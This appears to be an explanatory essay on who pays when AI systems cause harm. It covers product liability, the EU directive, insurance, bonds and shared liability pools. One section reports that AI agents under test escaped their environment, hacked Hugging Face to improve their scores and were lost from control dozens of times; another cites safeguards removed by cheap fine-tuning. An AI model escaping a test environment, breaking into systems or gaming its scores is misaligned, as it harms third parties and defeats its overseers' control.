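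Open-weight developers often rely on their licences, and permissive ones such as MIT and Apache supply the model "as is" and exclude liability. That would probably stop the software company from recovering its losses from the model's developer, but it should not stop the patient from claiming, because she never accepted the licence. Apart from the firm's lack of money, her problem is proving that the fault was in the original weights rather than the fine-tuning. An expert could check by putting the nurse's question to the original model, as long as somebody has kept a copy.

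Suing the volunteer is even less promising. Strict liability applies to people who sell products as a business, so the patient would have to prove that the volunteer was careless. A court could order Hugging Face to reveal the account details, but the volunteer might be a student abroad with no savings.

Hugging Face would rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts have not settled whether that protection covers a file of weights, and the protection has limits. In 2020 a California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable for a laptop battery that another business had sold through its site, because Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it. The comparison is weak because Hugging Face sells no copies of the volunteer's model, but it would be stronger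 if Hugging Face charged customers to run the model on its own service.

The cloud company's chips ran the software correctly. A court would probably treat the company like the clinic's electricity supplier, which also contributed to the accident but had no reason to foresee it. The patient would have a better case against the company if it had ignored reports that its chips were making arithmetic errors.

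She has the best chance of recovering damages from the software company and the clinic. The software company chose the model, put its name on the assistant and sold it for medical use. The clinic is normally responsible for its employees' mistakes and carries insurance against them, so it may have to pay for a fault it could not find or fix.

Even if she wins, the failed firm's absence can cost her money. Suppose $1.2 million of her loss is medical bills and lost earnings and $800,000 is pain and suffering. A California jury finds both companies negligent and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the failed firm and 40 percent to the software company. California makes each negligent defendant liable for all of the financial loss but only its own share of the pain and suffering. The software company would therefore owe $1.52 million, and the patient would lose the other $480,000.

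### The EU's new rules on defective software

A patient in the EU will soon have a simpler claim. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. The 1985 law still covers products launched before that date. The first published version of the directive covered only products launched "after 9 December", so those launched on that day would have fallen under neither law. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

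A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must all pass by the same date. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, so for a while her rights may depend on where she was hurt.

The Directive counts software as a product but doesn't define it, so the earlier question of whether weights are computer code could come up again. That question matters less here, because a component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that is part of a product. The dosing assistant is software, and the model inside it is at least a component. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the Directive does not exclude medical devices.

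The patient has to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Since few patients could show what went wrong inside a language model, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may try to rebut the presumption.

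Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover property or data that someone uses only for work. If the model had corrupted the clinic's records instead of harming a patient, the clinic could not claim under the Directive.

As manufacturer of the assistant, the software company is liable to the patient for the whole product, including the model inside it, and no contract can exclude that liability. The small firm could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. Because the patient can recover everything from any one of the liable businesses, she would get her full compensation from the software company, which would bear the loss caused by the small firm's failure.

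The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so the volunteer would probably escape liability. The small firm might not, because free supply can still be commercial, as it probably is when a firm gives away a model to attract paying customers. A clinic that builds its own tool from a free model can also become a manufacturer, because the definition includes those who make a product for their own use.

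A business that modifies a model takes on a manufacturer's liability if the modification is substantial, takes place outside the original manufacturer's control, and the business then supplies the new version or puts it into use. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it passes both parts of a test:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
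- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Someone who turns a general chatbot into a dosing assistant would probably become liable for its defects. They can escape liability if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. That defence works for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but it is harder to apply to a model, because fine-tuning can slightly change every weight. The modifier could still show that the model gave the same wrong answer before fine-tuning.

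The definition of control could also make the original developer of an open model liable for changes it had never seen. A manufacturer controls a modification if it "authorises or consents to" the change, and a court could treat an open licence, which permits everyone to modify the model, as consent. A narrower reading, which requires the developer to approve the particular change, seems more sensible.

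Cloud computing may count as a "related service", meaning a digital service without which a product cannot perform one of its functions. The provider can be liable if a defect in the service makes the product defective. A cloud company would therefore risk liability if its chips corrupted a model's calculations, but not if it correctly ran a faulty model.

### When the maker is abroad, out of time or gone

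If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, she can claim against the business that stored, packed or dispatched the product. According to EUbusiness, the aim is to ensure that a victim always has somebody in the EU to claim from.

Published weights make this aim harder to achieve, because a download passes through no warehouse and the developer may have no representative. The patient can then ask any distributor to name either a liable business in the EU or its own supplier, and a distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. If hosting a model makes Hugging Face a distributor, it has good reason to find out who its uploaders are. Hugging Face would presumably argue that it isn't a distributor because it only stores other people's files.

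The patient must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. Her right to sue also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. For example, suppose the small firm released its model in January 2027 and a software company released a substantially modified version in January 2030. A patient hurt in 2038 would be too late to sue over the original, but could sue over the modified version until January 2040.

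Article 8(5) allows, but does not require, member states to compensate victims who get nothing because the liable businesses are insolvent or no longer exist. They can use existing compensation schemes for particular sectors or create new ones, preferably without public money. If the software company had failed along with the small firm, the patient might therefore have a valid claim and no one to pay it. Proposals to make liability outlast the firm try to deal with this case.

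A company that builds a small developer's software into its own product can also agree in advance to waive its right to recover compensation from that developer. The patient's rights stay the same, but the developer has less reason to fear the cost of a faulty model.

### Carelessness claims and the AI Act

Claims outside the Directive, such as a clinic's claim for corrupted records, depend on national negligence laws. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

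The AI Act sets safety duties but does not provide compensation. It can still help an injured person indirectly, because under the new Directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. Most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, usually the original developer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification is significant. The guidelines suggest treating a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

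Gomes objects that the most dangerous modifications use far too little compute to reach any such threshold. He cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. The Product Liability Directive's own test might cover a business that did this, since removing safeguards increases the risk. But the business could argue that the AI Act's threshold should apply instead, because the Directive defers to product safety rules where they set a threshold. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could reject that argument.

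### What followed the breach of Hugging Face

It is fairly clear who controlled what in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had not published the weights. It ran the models, set their task and built the test environment. According to City & State PA (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. Hugging Face controlled its own servers and access credentials. The Associated Press reports that the agents got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

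OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets but had not affected other models, applications or software packages, according to a Vietnamese newspaper report, SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all material about the intrusion. They said the company may have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

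On 29 September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint, as summarised in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers meant to stop high-risk hacking, and that about 700 agents joined the attack to get data that would improve their scores. LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without permission. It does not seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

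The case depends partly on whose knowledge counts. California's anti-hacking law applies to someone who *knowingly* accesses a computer without permission, and OpenAI can argue that none of its staff knew what the agents were doing. LASST relies on AB 316, a Californian law that stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own. But LASST may still have to prove knowledge even if AB 316 blocks that defence. It also has to show that it lost money or property itself, and argues that it did because it diverted staff and funds to deal with the attack.

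California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not have to show such a loss. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance (an interference with the rights of the community). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI responds in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

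Bonta wants court-ordered safeguards, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty violations by each of the two defendants would cost $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If a million Californians had seen a misleading safety statement and the court counted each viewer as a violation by both defendants, the penalties would reach $5 billion. One of the defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that Bonta supervises.

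Neither suit would compensate Hugging Face's customers for the intrusion. Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's case, but federal and Californian anti-hacking laws would let it sue for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. It may prefer to settle any claim privately. If Nvidia's purchase goes through, Hugging Face will be owned by one of OpenAI's backers and suppliers.

### Whether responsibility can follow control

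In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal, a free program for building websites, proposes a general rule that each party should answer for the decisions it controlled. A model's developer controls training, testing and release. A host controls the checks it runs on files and the information it displays about them. A company that builds a product on the model decides what data and tools the model can reach and when a person must approve the model's actions. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

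Under this rule, OpenAI is responsible for its agents because it could have isolated them better or stopped the test. The rule also works fairly well for the dosing assistant. The software company did not train the model, but requiring a pharmacist to approve unusual doses would have worked anyway. Hugging Face could not have tested every model for bad medical advice, but it could have displayed a warning once it knew of the fault.

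The rule works less well after a model is released. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) points out that anyone who runs a model privately can disable its watermarks, so investigators may be unable to trace an attack to a particular model, let alone a person. Nobel and colleagues mention WormGPT, which criminals built on the open model GPT-J to write malware and phishing emails. The criminals are clearly responsible in that case, but a victim is unlikely to find them.

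De Gregorio also argues that broad duties of care are unfair to open-weight developers, who cannot see or control later uses, and that such duties favour closed models. This is persuasive for misuse and for changes that strangers make, but much less so for a fault that was already in the weights. A carmaker is still liable for brakes that were defective when the car left the factory, even though it does not control the car after selling it. The small firm controlled its model until the day of release and could have tested the model's advice on drug doses.

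American courts have disagreed about whether a company must still control a product to be liable for a public nuisance. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because a manufacturer generally does not control its product after the sale. The judges also worried about making manufacturers liable forever. In 2017 a California appeals court had held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint decades earlier, although they no longer controlled the paint. A state that sued over published model weights would probably rely on the California decision.

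If liability depends on present control, developers also have a reason to give that control up. Under the new EU Directive, a manufacturer that can still supply updates is liable for failing to provide the ones needed for safety. A company that serves closed weights can clearly supply them. An open-weight developer can only publish a corrected version, and a court may or may not consider that enough. A developer that dismissed its maintenance team could argue that it could no longer do even that.

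American rules on warnings may create a similar incentive. In many states, a seller that learns of a serious danger after the sale must warn users if it can identify them and reach them effectively. A developer that collected no contact details from the people who downloaded its model could more easily argue that it had no way to warn them. A legislature could correct this by giving some legal protection to developers who keep a contact list and send prompt warnings, much as De Gregorio suggests protecting those who test and document their models well.

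## Can liability be made to outlast the firm that created the risk?

A patient who wins her case can still lose part of her compensation if the firm at fault has closed. Firms also have little reason, while still in business, to prevent harm they will never have to pay for. Several proposals would make someone pay when the firm cannot, and the nuclear, oil and carbon-storage industries already have such rules.

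### Why a firm ignores harm it cannot pay for

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) studies people and firms that might cause more harm than they could pay for, whom economists call judgment-proof. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000.

Suppose an AI firm is worth $10 billion and its new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A safety measure that costs $0.5 billion would cut the chance to 0.1 percent. The firm's saving from the measure is

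**saving = (p − p′) × the smaller of A and H**

where *p* and *p′* are the chances of harm without and with the measure, *A* is the firm's assets and *H* is the harm.

| | If the firm could pay for all the harm | If it can pay only $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected liability without the measure | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Expected liability with the measure | $0.1 billion | $0.01 billion |
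| What the measure saves the firm | $0.9 billion | $0.09 billion |
| Whether the firm spends $0.5 billion on it | Yes | No |

The limit also affects whether the firm releases the model at all. With the safety measure, a release costs society $0.6 billion ($0.5 billion for the measure and $0.1 billion in expected harm). The firm skips the measure and expects to pay only $0.1 billion, so it would release a model that earned it $0.2 billion.

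Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful firm owes nothing under negligence. If courts treated the measure as part of reasonable care, a firm would buy it under negligence if it were worth more than $50 billion, compared with about $56 billion under strict liability. A firm worth $10 billion would not buy it under either rule.

The largest laboratories are worth far more than that. Anthropic, at a valuation of $2 trillion, could in principle pay for $100 billion of harm, although its shares would probably fall steeply after such a disaster. But *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) points out that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and that an AI system might help someone release a worse virus. The problem is therefore most serious for small developers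 and for extreme harms.

The problem gets worse the longer the harm takes to occur, because the firm may close first. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish an injurer who cannot pay from one who is never held responsible. The volunteer who fine-tuned the dosing model under a pseudonym is the second kind, and a closed firm resembles both. If the $10 billion firm has only a 21 percent chance of lasting until the harm occurs, as in the first section's example, the safety measure is worth about $19 million to it.

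### Strict liability and damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. He thinks negligence law holds them to too low a standard. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the example of a driver who hits someone with a large SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a big vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that runs all the standard tests will probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the model's safeguards were weak.

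Strict liability would also give developers a reason to look for new precautions, whereas negligence law requires only established ones. But strict liability does not help when the harm exceeds the firm's assets, so Weil adds punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. He would apply them to near misses, meaning smaller harms that could easily have been catastrophes.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, so it awards each of the hundred another $20 million. The developer pays for the risk of catastrophe while it still has money, since nobody could collect $1 trillion from it afterwards.

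American courts would resist punitive damages of this size. They normally require malice or recklessness, and the punitive damages in the example are 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, although judges may also consider the harm that could have happened. Legislatures could remove the malice requirement, as Weil suggests, but not the constitutional limit.

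The method also depends on frequent near misses. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, and the firm can pay up to $10 billion each time, punitive damages can make it account for a $10 trillion catastrophe. If there are only ten, the largest catastrophe they can make it account for is $100 billion. A firm might also learn to prevent the embarrassing small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. The discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger and proposes larger awards where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

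### Making hosts and users pay for an ultrahazardous activity

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Keith Porcaro (2026) proposes extending strict liability beyond developers. An ultrahazardous activity, such as blasting with dynamite, remains seriously dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro argues that advanced AI qualifies because no safeguard can fully remove the risks it creates for computer systems. The company that hosts a model and the person who uses it could then be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect full damages from either.

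These parties are running the model when the harm occurs, so the rule does not depend on the developer's survival. A cloud company would have reason to ask what its customers were running and whether they had insurance. It might also refuse unfamiliar models, which would hurt researchers and small firms that had done nothing wrong.

Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved the "abnormally dangerous" label for activities that risk injury or property damage, not data theft. The activity usually has to be uncommon, too. Driving kills many people but is too common to qualify, and running an open-weight model in a clinic may soon be common as well. The label is easier to apply to training the most powerful models or testing their ability to hack, which few companies do.

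Nuclear law offers a narrower way to extend responsibility. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate. A similar rule could make a laboratory pay for harm done with closed weights stolen from it. The rule would fit published weights badly, because their developer released them to everyone deliberately.

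### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that covered the whole $100 billion would charge the firm about $1 billion without the safety measure and $0.1 billion with it, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The firm would buy the measure because it would save $0.9 billion in premiums. But the firm would not buy such a policy voluntarily, since nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never have to bear, so the government would have to make insurance compulsory.

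The insurer must also be able to see how careful the firm is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that insurance weakens the incentive to take care if premiums do not depend on how careful the firm is. A fully insured firm whose premium was $1 billion with or without the safety measure would save nothing by adopting it, whereas an uninsured firm would save $0.09 billion.

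A government could instead allow only firms with enough assets to release powerful models. That would not weaken the incentives of firms that qualify, but it would exclude some firms that should be allowed to release their models. A $100 billion minimum would exclude our firm even if its model brought $5 billion of benefits and $1 billion of expected harm. Shavell finds that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm an accident could cause.

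Weil wants the required cover to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover the model or investors to put up enough money instead. He was still proposing this, along with strict liability and punitive damages, in a February talk at Harvard College (2026).

Insurers would first have to estimate the risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses are random and that an insurer can assess their probability and severity. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but AI insurers have few claims to learn from, and the models change every few months.

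A shared model can also cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1 percent chance of a $2 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $20 million. If the only risk is a flaw in a model that all the clinics use, the average annual cost is still $20 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion in the other, so it needs far larger reserves.

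### What insurers cover in 2026

Many businesses may already have some cover for AI without knowing it, because their policies neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent exposure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all kinds of AI harm seen so far.

Some insurers are now closing this gap. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. A software company that renews its policy without reading it carefully could lose cover for its dosing assistant.

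Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when AI tools malfunction. These policies can help a business with an ordinary claim, but they cover far less than $100 billion.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers two ways to provide more coverage. One is for the leading AI companies to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its policyholders own. The members would know more about each other's risks than an outside insurer would, but the mutual could not pay out more than its members and its own insurers could supply.

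Insurers could also sell catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and receive interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The money remains available even if the developer goes bankrupt. But investors would first want a costly assessment of the risk, and AI companies know much more about their own models than any investor does.

### Bonds posted before release

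A government could require a developer to post a bond before publishing a model. The developer would either deposit money with a third party, to be returned after a fixed period if nobody had a valid claim, or buy a guarantee from a financial company. A properly drafted bond would remain available to victims even if the developer went bankrupt, and the developer's owners could not pay the money out to themselves.

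A bond does not add to a firm's assets, so even if the $10 billion firm pledged everything it had, it would still lose at most $10 billion. The safety measure would still be worth only $0.09 billion to it. Bonds are therefore better suited to moderate, predictable costs that might arise after a firm no longer exists.

Plugging an oil well is such a cost. The US Bureau of Land Management requires companies that drill on federal land to post bonds, so that it can plug the wells and restore the land if a company fails to. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2019 that the minimum bond was $10,000 for all of a company's wells on one lease, $25,000 for all its wells in a state and $150,000 for all its wells nationwide. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), these amounts dated from 1951 and 1960.

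GAO found that the average bond was $2,122 per well. WORC, a network of campaign groups in the western United States, cites GAO's estimates that restoring a site costs about $20,000 for a cheap well and $145,000 for an expensive one. The average bond would cover about 11 percent of the lower cost and less than 2 percent of the higher. Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report urges BLM to increase bonds for onshore federal leases* (2019) reports that about 84 percent of the bonds GAO could match to wells were probably too small.

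When the bond on an oil or gas well is too small to cover cleanup and nobody else is liable, the well is orphaned and taxpayers pay. On tribal land, a tribe or its members may have to pay instead, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas*.

The bureau could have required larger bonds. Its rules required it to review bonds every five years, but it failed to obtain most of the increases it found necessary, according to GAO findings reported in Petroleum News. In June 2024 it finally raised the minimum bond for a single lease to $150,000, to be phased in by June 2027.

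A bond for AI models should therefore rise automatically with inflation and be based on a current estimate of costs. The amount would be easiest to set for upkeep, such as collecting fault reports and publishing warnings. If this work cost $50,000 a year, a $500,000 bond would pay for ten years of it after the developer closed, ignoring inflation and interest. The right bond for a catastrophe would be harder to calculate than the cost of plugging a well.

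### Making competitors cover the shortfall

Friedman proposes that other frontier AI companies pay the damages that the responsible company cannot. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on the state associations that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

In the running example, the other companies would face a 1 percent chance of paying $90 billion, an expected cost of $0.9 billion. The safety measure would cut that to $0.09 billion, saving them a combined $0.81 billion. That is more than the measure's $0.5 billion cost, so they would have reason to demand it or even pay for it.

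Getting the other companies to act together is harder. If there are nine of them and they share the liability equally, the measure saves each one $90 million. Each would pay about $56 million if they split the cost equally, so all nine would gain from an agreement. But a company that refused to join would save $90 million without paying anything if the other eight went ahead. A law could prevent this by letting a majority of the companies set safety terms for all of them.

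The members must also have enough money. Nine companies worth $10 billion each could cover $90 billion only by giving up everything they had. If there were only four, they could pay $40 billion at most, and the measure would save them $0.36 billion. The responsible firm would save another $0.09 billion, but the total would still be below $0.5 billion, so the industry as a whole would decline the measure. A real disaster would probably also reduce the value of every AI company just when the members had to pay.

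Friedman would set each company's share according to its riskiness, using figures such as its compute, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These figures are easy to measure, but they reflect a company's size rather than its care, so a careful company would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. Audited test results would give companies a better incentive to be careful, though they are harder to compare.

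Companies might also become more reckless if they expected competitors to pay. Friedman's main answer is that competitors should pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. He recognises that its staff and technology could then go to a less careful buyer in bankruptcy, so he also considers having competitors pay earlier, as a loan. He adds that a company unable to pay full damages already leaves part of the cost to the public. Competitors are better placed than the public to notice recklessness and object to it.

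Companies that monitor each other need to talk, which raises the risk of collusion. Friedman would exempt genuine safety agreements from competition law if necessary. But in the same meetings, companies could agree to delay products that customers want, or set a safety standard that only the largest companies can afford to meet. Publishing the agreements and giving a competition authority the power to cancel them would reduce this risk.

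The scheme depends on a court first finding somebody liable. If developers usually win such cases, their competitors have little to fear and so little reason to watch them.

### How American nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a similar pool for the US nuclear industry. It has two layers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

| Part of the damages | Who pays | Maximum |
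|---|---|---|
| The first $500 million | The insurer of the reactor that had the accident | $500 million |
| Damages above that | The owners of all 95 large reactors, in equal shares | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Anything more | Nobody automatically, though Congress can decide to pay | No fixed amount |

The layers add up to about $15.5 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the pool at more than $16 billion, probably because the law allows a 5 percent surcharge. Owners pay into the upper layer only after an accident. The American Nuclear Society says they pay in annual instalments, which the government adjusts for inflation every five years. The well-plugging bonds were not adjusted for inflation.

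No accident has drawn on the pool's upper layer. The worst American nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. So the Act shows that competitors will accept shared liability, but not that they would all pay promptly after a disaster.

The nuclear industry also offers some support for Friedman's idea that companies with shared risks will monitor each other. After Three Mile Island, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from other plants to inspect each one. The pool may have helped motivate them, but they also feared that another accident would turn the public and regulators against the whole industry. AI companies could have the same fear without any liability rule.

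The Act limits what the industry owes but not, as Kierans and colleagues point out, the harm an accident can do. A $16 billion pool would cover only 16 percent of the damage in the running example. The safety measure would save the pool's members and the firm a combined total of only about $0.14 billion, so they would still have no financial reason to buy it.

Weil therefore considers the Act a poor model for AI. It helps to compensate victims, but leaves the public bearing the most extreme risks. He thinks this is more acceptable for reactors than for powerful AI systems, because regulators know how to make reactors safe, while nobody knows how to make powerful AI systems reliably safe. Supporters of a cap can reply that without one, private companies might never have built reactors.

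### Transferring a risk to the state after a fixed period

EU Directive 2009/31 allows companies to store carbon dioxide permanently underground, where it might leak centuries later, when the company may no longer exist. A company must provide financial security before it starts injecting the gas. After it closes the site, it must keep monitoring for leaks and repair any that appear.

Responsibility can pass to the state once the company has sealed the site and removed its equipment, and all the evidence indicates that the gas will stay there permanently. The company must normally wait at least 20 years after closure, though the authority can shorten this if it is convinced sooner. The company must also pay at least the expected cost of 30 years of monitoring. If the state later discovers that the company was negligent or hid information, it can recover its costs from the company, provided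 the company still exists.

Few European sites are old enough to have reached this stage, so the arrangement is largely untested. In principle, it corrects the main fault of the well-plugging bonds, because the company must pay a realistic share of the later costs before the state releases it.

A government could accept retired AI models on similar terms. If a public agency needed $50,000 a year to store a model's weights, read fault reports and publish warnings, about $865,000 invested at a 4 percent return after inflation would fund 30 years of this work. The developer should pay in instalments from the day of release, because many small firms would fail before a payment due 20 years later.

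The comparison with stored gas fails for published weights, because no agency could monitor every copy the way engineers can measure whether gas is escaping from a sealed reservoir. The state could take over issuing warnings, but it could never certify that the danger had ended. Closed weights are more like stored gas, since an agency could inspect the place where it kept them.

### Whether lawsuits suit frontier AI

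Some critics don't want developers to face more liability of any kind. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) argues that American tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, is "ill-suited" to governing frontier AI development. He mainly objects to making developers pay when other people misuse their models.

Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. A fraud victim cannot sue the telephone company that carried the call, because people can misuse such a basic service in endless ways. He also imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything its drinkers do. If intelligence makes almost any harm foreseeable, a test based on foreseeable harm sets no clear limit on a developer's liability.

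Ball has practical objections too. Lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money, so if a small company built a harmful product on Anthropic's model, they would probably sue Anthropic. Judges and juries with no technical training would set the first safety standards by deciding whichever cases happened to reach them. He also reports that only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the US scheme for vaccine injuries.

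Under his alternative, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that chose to join and met the standards could not be sued over other people's misuse of their models unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body ignored violations, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose this protection.

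The telephone comparison is persuasive for ordinary fraud committed with a general chatbot. It is weaker for a model that gives exceptional help with building weapons, since the developer can test for that ability before release. Like De Gregorio's objection to broad duties of care, it does not excuse faults already in the weights. Ball accepts that a power company should pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire, and that OpenAI should probably pay if a model escaped from a test and defrauded people. So even if he is right about misuse, a firm can still owe damages for its own mistakes and be too poor to pay them.

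Weil responds to the concern about juries by arguing that strict liability spares them the hardest technical question, which is whether a developer took reasonable care. They would still have to decide what caused the harm and, for punitive damages, how likely a catastrophe had been. He adds that regulators have to estimate the same risks before anyone has seen how the system fails. He also thinks governments should subsidise any wider social benefits of AI directly instead of letting developers avoid paying for harm.

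### The effect on open releases

Ball warns that any liability rule would in practice become strict liability for open-weight developers, because a victim could always argue that the developer would have had more control over the model if it had kept the weights closed. A developer that was careful in every other way might therefore never be able to prove it had done enough.

Insurance would also cost an open-weight developer more at the start. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a $2 million injury. A closed-model developer would pay about $100,000 a year for cover and could stop paying when it switched the model off. An open-weight developer would need cover for as long as people kept using copies of the model. Buying ten years of cover in advance would cost about $1 million before interest, more than a student or a small charity could pay.

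Strict rules might then drive open releases abroad or onto anonymous accounts. Gomes notes that liability influences commercial companies but does nothing about misuse by people with no business to protect. Weil recognises this limit and adds that a powerful open release might push competing laboratories to hurry and neglect safety, but no court would hold the first developer liable for a competitor's accident. He suggests that open releases may need some direct regulation.

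A tiered liability shield could protect most open releases. Developers of models with no dangerous capabilities would need no insurance and would be liable only for negligence. Those in a middle tier could earn some protection by testing their models, keeping a contact list and posting a bond for upkeep. Only developers of the most capable models would need to buy large insurance policies or join a shared pool.

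Deciding which tier a model belongs in is difficult. The small firm's model could not help anyone build a weapon, so it would probably go in the lowest tier, yet it could still kill a patient. Fine-tuning could also move a model into a higher tier after release, so the shield should protect the original developer but not a company that puts the model to a risky use.

### Which rules would help when the developer is gone

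Suppose the software company that sold the dosing assistant has now failed too, like the small firm, and the clinic was not careless. The patient is still owed $2 million.

| Rule | Whether the patient could collect |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for developers | No, since a valid claim against an empty company is worth nothing |
| Punitive damages for near misses | No, although the threat might have made the firm more careful earlier |
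| Joint liability for hosts and users | Possibly, from the clinic or the cloud company, if a court called this use of AI ultrahazardous |
| Insurance renewed every year | Probably not, if the injury happened after the last policy ended |
| Insurance or a bond paid for in advance | Yes, until the cover expires or the money runs out |
| Shared residual liability | Not under Friedman's version, which covers only catastrophes at frontier companies |
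| Transfer to the state | Yes, if the law gave the state a duty to compensate as well as to monitor |

Ordinary insurance would not normally cover her injury, because it happened two years after the firm closed and stopped paying premiums. Some policies cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. Others cover injuries that happen during that time, even if the claim comes later.

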